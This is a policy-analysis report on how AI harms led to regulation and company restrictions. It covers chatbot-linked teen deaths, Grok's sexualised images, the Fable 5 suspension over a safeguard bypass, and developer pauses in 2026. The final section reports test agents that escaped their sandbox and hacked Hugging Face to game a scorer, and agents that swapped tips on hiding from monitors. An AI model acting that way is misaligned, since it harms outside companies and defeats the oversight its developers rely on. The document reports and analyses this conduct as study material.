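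### The FTC's orders and California's SB 243

The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested these products, limited their use by children and told parents about the risks. The orders required information but restricted nothing. (The wider FTC probe of AI developers reported in September 2026 is a separate matter.)

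The Raines' lawsuit came 16 days before these orders but probably influenced them less than that timing suggests. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of this kind, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). In mid-August, Reuters had also revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The suit may have added urgency, but the FTC had good reasons to act without it.

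California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is an even better example of a misleading lag. News reports often connect it with Adam Raine, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, 48 days after Raine's parents sued. But Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill on 30 January, 208 days before the suit and 71 days before Raine died (Digital Policy Alert gives a timeline). A Senate committee considered it on 8 April (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), and the full Senate passed it by 28 votes to 5 in June, well before the public had heard of the case.

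Garcia's lawsuit is a more plausible influence on the bill than the Raines', since she sued 100 days before Padilla introduced it and then campaigned for it. The Raines' suit could have affected only the last few weeks, when the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and Newsom decided whether to sign it. The Senate's vote suggests that the bill would probably have passed without their suit.

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI system if users could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. For users they know to be minors, they must also provide reminders to take breaks and guard against sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out this provision for its potential cost to companies.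 The deaths helped SB 243 become law but were not enough to secure a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed the day he signed SB 243. That bill would have barred minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and Newsom said it could amount to a total ban.

### Grok on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs, asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. More than half of the images it found showed people in "minimal attire", mostly women, and about 2 per cent of these people appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation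 on Grok* (2026).

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted sexualised images that appeared to show children in a sample and extrapolated from it, so the figure is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

By 2 January 2026 the images were international news. X changed its position three times in the following two weeks:

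- At the start of January it warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It left the tool as it was.
- On 9 January it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.
- By 15 January it had announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

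The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the last of these steps reportedly did not cover the separate Grok assistant within X, and that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. Reuters later found that Grok still produced such images, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October.

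Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Malaysia restored access after about 12 days and Indonesia after about 22, once X had promised safeguards. On 5 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had given X until 9 January to explain itself, and it opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*), then opened its own investigation on 26 January.

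Before the scandal, X had announced no plan to restrict the tool and had only recently made it easier to use. This is strong evidence that outside pressure changed its decision. The press coverage, the two blocks and the British threats all came within ten days, so we cannot say which mattered most.

The investigations have been slow. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content on 14 October, 275 days after opening it, and had not reached a finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had discovered that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, a fault that had little to do with Grok and that the company fixed at once. The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or only better enforcement of its existing rules.

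### The EU ban

The EU also chose to legislate. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The proposal did not ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

In mid-January the European Parliament said it would push for one, and on 18 March two of its committees backed an amendment by 101 votes to 9, Eunews reported. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers in charge, told Euronews (2026) that there seemed to be a gap in the law and that "the Omnibus was seen as an opportunity to address that". This is a clear example of Kingdon's theory. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the package on 7 May, and it came into force on 27 July.

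The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission confirmed that day in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It prohibits selling, supplying or using in the EU any AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

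The Grok scandal very probably explains why the omnibus contained the ban, but it explains less about the date. As Tech Policy Press pointed out, the EU wanted to finish the package before August, when the duties it was postponing would begin to apply. If the scandal had happened a year later, supporters of a ban would have had to find or write another bill.

In Britain, by contrast, the proposals predated the shock. Ministers had announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the scandal (Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*). Parliament had also made it a crime in 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until early February 2026. The scandal therefore seems to have changed the start date of a law whose content was already settled.

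### Lag from harm and lag from publicity

The table below dates publicity for the two deaths from the day of the lawsuit. For Grok, it dates harm from 25 December and publicity from 2 January.

| Case | Harm to publicity | Publicity to company action | Publicity to regulator action | Publicity to law in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 237 days | Within 1 day (hotline pop-up); 399 days (end of open-ended chat for minors) | 51 days (Texas inquiry); 324 days (FTC orders) | 436 days (SB 243) |
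| Adam Raine | 137 days | 34 days (parental controls) | 16 days (FTC orders) | 128 days (SB 243, introduced before the suit) |
| Grok images | 8 days | 7 days (subscribers only); 13 days (limit on editing real people) | 8 days (Indonesia's block); 10 days (Ofcom's investigation) | 334 days (EU ban) |

OpenAI launched parental controls 171 days after Adam Raine's death. The public did not know of the case for the first 137 days, some of which his family spent grieving, looking for an explanation and preparing a lawsuit. But the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm while he was alive. If they are right, OpenAI had evidence of the danger before he died but did not publicly act on it until the case became known.

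The wider problem was also steady, and mostly out of public view until the lawsuits drew attention to specific cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people.

Grok posted its images publicly, so the harm became known almost as soon as it occurred. The scandal therefore fit the definition of a focusing event much more closely than the teenage users' deaths did. X also faced governments that could block it. X acted within days, while Character.AI took more than a year to reach its strictest measure.

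### Features and users, but not training

These shocks led to many restrictions, but none limited how capable a model developers could train. One reason is that the victims were easy to identify. A bereaved parent or a woman in a faked photograph can sue, complain to a regulator or testify to a committee about a particular product, but nobody can yet identify the victims of an unfinished model.

Existing law also covered much of the harm. Garcia relied on ordinary product liability and negligence claims. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023, and child sexual abuse images were illegal long before anyone could make them with AI. To limit training, officials would have needed new powers and would have had to show that a less capable model would have been safer. But the complaints were about chatbots that kept teenagers talking and an image tool with weak filters.

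The remedies also cost the companies little, because Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than 10 per cent of its users, and X could block a type of request without retraining Grok. Halting training would have cost far more. Investors do not seem to have expected a halt, since xAI announced $20 billion in new funding on 6 January, during the scandal. OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it already had newer models and said that few people still chose the old one.

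### Displacement and privacy

Critics object that such measures move the harm somewhere else, since a lonely teenager who loses one chatbot may find a less careful one. Teenagers can also lie about their age, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, noted that Character.AI had only asked users for a date of birth. The company promised better age checks, but experts doubted that these would work or would address the wider harms of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

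The EU ban faces the same difficulty. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible, according to research reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities to supervise the AI Act.

Supporters can reply that a measure can be worthwhile without stopping every determined user. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photographs probably did it because it took only a few words in an app they already had open. Regulators can also make the alternatives harder to find. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.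 The supporters' argument is convincing for casual abuse of photographs, but weaker for a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot and has more reason to look for another. It is too early to say whether the people in the photographs or teenage users have come to less harm.

Critics object on privacy grounds that a company cannot exclude children without also checking adults. Face scans and identity checks create records that hackers can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. OpenAI tries to avoid asking everyone for documents by estimating age from how people use ChatGPT, but it has to analyse everyone's behaviour to do so. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can then prove their age.

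Alerts to parents raise a harder problem, because some teenagers turn to a chatbot to discuss something they cannot tell their parents, and a few are in danger at home. OpenAI responds that parents cannot read the conversations, that trained staff review possible emergencies, and that a missed warning could lead to a death. OpenAI's response is a good argument for alerts about suicide. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to teenagers whose accounts it had banned for violent activity, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its announcement. OpenAI says the new alerts are narrow and not meant to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger.

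## The limited release of Claude Mythos and the suspension of Fable 5

The restrictions that followed the teenagers' deaths and the Grok scandal covered particular features and users. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model from the public because of the harm it could do to other people's computers. Two months later it publicly released a version with strong safeguards. Three days after that, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user.

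Press accounts sometimes confuse the models involved. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected defenders of computer systems. The government issued its June order because of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5.

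### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan a general release. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company promised these groups up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

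In the preceding weeks Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Anthropic described these flaws only after the maintainers had repaired them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that does not reveal the flaw but will let Anthropic prove later what it had found.

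The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, including capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

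The simulated company network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10.

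GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, also took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that it averaged about 22 steps, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. By that measure, Anthropic was withholding a capability that OpenAI's customers could soon get. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argues that only an early version of Mythos Preview was that close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at turning flaws into working attacks, and several of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy to reveal the gap. The limited release probably kept some of Mythos Preview's dangerous capability out of general use for longer than two weeks.

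Anthropic learned of the danger from its own work, so Mythos Preview was not an external shock to Anthropic. Besides security concerns, a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity could have led it to limit the release. AISI's results make the security reason credible, and so does Anthropic's statement at the time that it needed better safeguards before allowing wider use, and would try them out on a less capable Opus model. It had published no condition for wider use when it held back the first Claude in 2022.

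The announcement was an external shock to banks, governments and rival developers. Governments wanted independent verification of Anthropic's claims, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and AISI's early access let Britain provide it. JPMorganChase was part of the project from the start, but most banks were not, and many run old, complicated software that would be slow to repair. The US government responded in June with an executive order that put the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs and listed community banks among the businesses that needed help.

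### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

The seven-day lag is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI had started restricting cyber capabilities 61 days before Anthropic's announcement. It launched its programme for vetted users on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026)). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the measures precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. By April, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High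 rating, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). It justified releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber by citing its own "increasingly more capable models" of the next few months (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)).

The two companies' approaches also differed. Anthropic withheld its best general-purpose model from the public. OpenAI trained a copy of a model already on sale to refuse fewer security requests, and widened its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It then released GPT-5.5 generally and limited only a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went into preview on 7 May (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). If OpenAI had been copying Anthropic's caution, it would probably have held back GPT-5.5 itself.

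OpenAI's own thresholds therefore explain its restrictions better than Mythos does. Mythos may have affected the date of the April announcement or the scale of the expansion, but OpenAI had not previously published a planned date to compare with the actual one.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity 56 days after the Glasswing announcement. He told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days, by 1 August. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to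 choose. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Mythos Preview probably shaped the order. Anthropic says it worked with several departments on the approach for the ten weeks up to 30 June, so the work would have begun about 21 April, two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. The clearinghouse and the trusted partners also resemble Anthropic's own project. The order cannot have been a response to Fable, since Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that Politico published a nearly identical draft on 22 May. One of the few changes was to the length of the government's access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group,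 reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

### Nineteen days without Fable

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing | −7 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders | 0 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models for everyone | 3 |
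| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations | 17 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 22 |

Anthropic had prepared for trouble with Fable's safeguards by investing substantially in them before anyone ordered it to. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also tested them for thousands of hours with outside groups, including AISI and the US government. American officials had therefore worked with the safeguards before their government effectively reversed the launch.

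The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

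The three days are counted from Fable's launch. The shock that prompted the letter was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Neither side has published the date the government learned of the report. If the researchers did the work after the launch, the letter came less than three days after that shock.

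### The dispute over the flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which came from David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that the result amounted to a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

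Anthropic replied on the day of the letter that the flaw was narrow. It had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes this flaw from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once and which no tester had yet found. The company argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow flaw, no developer could release anything.

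Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, suspending Fable kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from such results, but some outsiders agreed with it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who had reviewed the findings said the Amazon team had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on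 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*). The government has published no test results that contradict Anthropic's.

Officials could still have reasonably feared undiscovered gaps in Fable's safeguards. Those safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had found a gap in them within days. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and its two statements do not address Sacks's claim that the company refused to fix or withdraw the model when asked. But any developer's safeguards could have undiscovered gaps, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute at the time. The quick settlement is some evidence against that suspicion.

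### The new classifier

Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass would have to get through these before it reached anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within this margin.

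During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against that technique. The company claims that the classifier blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases", and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts, how it varied them or who counted the successes. The figure also does not apply to other techniques.

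A persistent attacker may get past even a very high block rate. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice, Anthropic might notice and ban someone who kept trying. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to detect repeated attempts.

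The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This evidence is favourable, but it comes through Anthropic, includes no numbers and does not confirm the 99 per cent figure. It is also awkward for the government, because the praise covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

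On 30 June, the day before Fable returned, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit new ways round the safeguards. The same day, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. They proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale might have helped the two sides argue about the same question in June.

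Anthropic added the new classifier to get Fable back on sale, but it also blocks more of ordinary customers' harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained within days of the model's return that it had become worse.

### How the government acted in three days

No American statute gave officials the power to recall an AI model. The voluntary scheme in Trump's order, which agencies had not yet designed, did not give them that power either. The Commerce Department did have authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs what Americans may send abroad.

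Normally an agency that wants a new rule has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which takes months. Under the export regulations, the department can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it needs a licence for a particular item, effective immediately. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications do. The department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Italy's regulator also acted quickly against ChatGPT in 2023 because it could use an existing data protection law to stop the service.

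The department may have stretched the power too far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems:

- Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted access for foreigners from everywhere.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company *releases* the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

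The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on many of its answers. But the regulations already exclude the compiled form of ordinary software from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. He suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves.

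A legally doubtful order can still work quickly if the company obeys it. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, so a long court fight would have hurt the company even if it won. Legion Legaltech, a customer, did not sue until 23 June, 11 days after the letter, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

### Testing before later releases

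Anthropic had already been letting American officials test models before release for nearly two years. To end the suspension, it promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also assign engineers to help test these models, set aside computing power for the work, and report serious jailbreaks promptly. In its letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department had already recorded a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*).

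These promises are voluntary in form, as the June order requires, but Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. In June, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* had complained that the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing and then, ten days later, used the fastest and least accountable instrument it had. Asked in July what would happen if a developer did not come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

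OpenAI was the first rival affected by the change. On 26 June, at the government's request, Altman announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go first to partners the administration had approved, and only later to everyone else (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government process should become "the long-term default". This objection is good evidence that OpenAI would not have chosen these terms on its own, and it had made GPT-5.5 generally available only two months earlier.

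It is less clear that the Fable suspension caused the request. Trump's order already said that the government would help select trusted partners, so officials might have asked OpenAI for a limited release anyway. The suspension mattered more to OpenAI's answer, because the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could act against a developer that refused.

Members of both parties wanted clearer rules. A group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June that it appeared to be making a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier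 developers. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

Glasswing lasted 182 days as a separate project. On 6 October Anthropic merged it into a larger programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Glasswing's members moved to the level called Specialized Access. The programme now includes Mythos 5.1 as well as Anthropic's generally available models.

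## The Hugging Face attack and the developers' pauses of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In July, developers began to pause work voluntarily after AI systems they were testing had broken into other companies' computers. OpenAI, whose systems were responsible for the first breach that became public, paused most often.

### The attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It tested tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by using software tools. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have access to the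 internet or to one another, but many of them got both.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, found that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents given them looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

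OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

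The attack was therefore OpenAI's own accident rather than an external shock to it. But OpenAI had earlier warnings, so its responses before and after the attack can be compared. In early July, it paused its cyber tests for about two days in response to similar behaviour. After the attack, it stopped some of its work for weeks. By then, the agents had gone further and had harmed another company, which had told the public.

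### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, three other leading developers reported breaches of their own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates:

- 30 July: Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. It had found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- 5 August: Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company. The model had reached the internet during a security test by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several developers.
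- 18 September: Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a security test. It disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's, which came nine days later, after Anthropic had searched its old tests for the same kind of behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face may also have led the Journal to question Google. But Google disclosed its breaches about four months after they happened, and the immediate reason for the timing was a reporter's question.

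More cases involving OpenAI emerged. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests. In September Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. The agents had exchanged tips there for about two months on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Transluce, a research lab, reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 September but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents.

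### What stopped and for how long

Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It carries more risk than earlier stages because the model often works with real software tools. The table lists the developers' pauses from July to December. Where a developer gave no exact date, the table gives the range of possible dates based on other evidence.

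| Developer | What stopped | What continued | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym tests | Research that met new controls | 20 July | Still off on 26 August |
| OpenAI | All use and training of the research model behind most of the attack | Work on other models | 25 July | No restart date published in August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Research that met new controls | Between 20 July and 4 August | Two weeks later |
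| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | 7 August | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | 18 August or earlier | 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | August or earlier | Several weeks later |
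| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | 15 September or earlier | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Between 20 and 25 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Access to GPT-6 Astra | 28 September | No date announced |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Access to current models | November | January 2027 at the earliest |

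OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the attack and to Astra, its next flagship model, which it said had not been involved in the attack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

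The dates suggest that the attack, not Astra's rating, led to the two-week pause. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It seems to have ended by then, since the company contrasted it with the largest run, which "remains on hold". If so, the pause began no later than 4 August, two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face attack and says its purpose was to harden the company's training systems.

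OpenAI was less direct with reporters. Fortune quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. The safeguards include more than the pause, so both accounts can be true. But a company has an obvious reason to say it is raising standards rather than making repairs after an accident. The attack very probably caused the two-week pause, while Astra's test results account for the restrictions of 7 August. The attack and the test results probably both helped to keep the largest run on hold.

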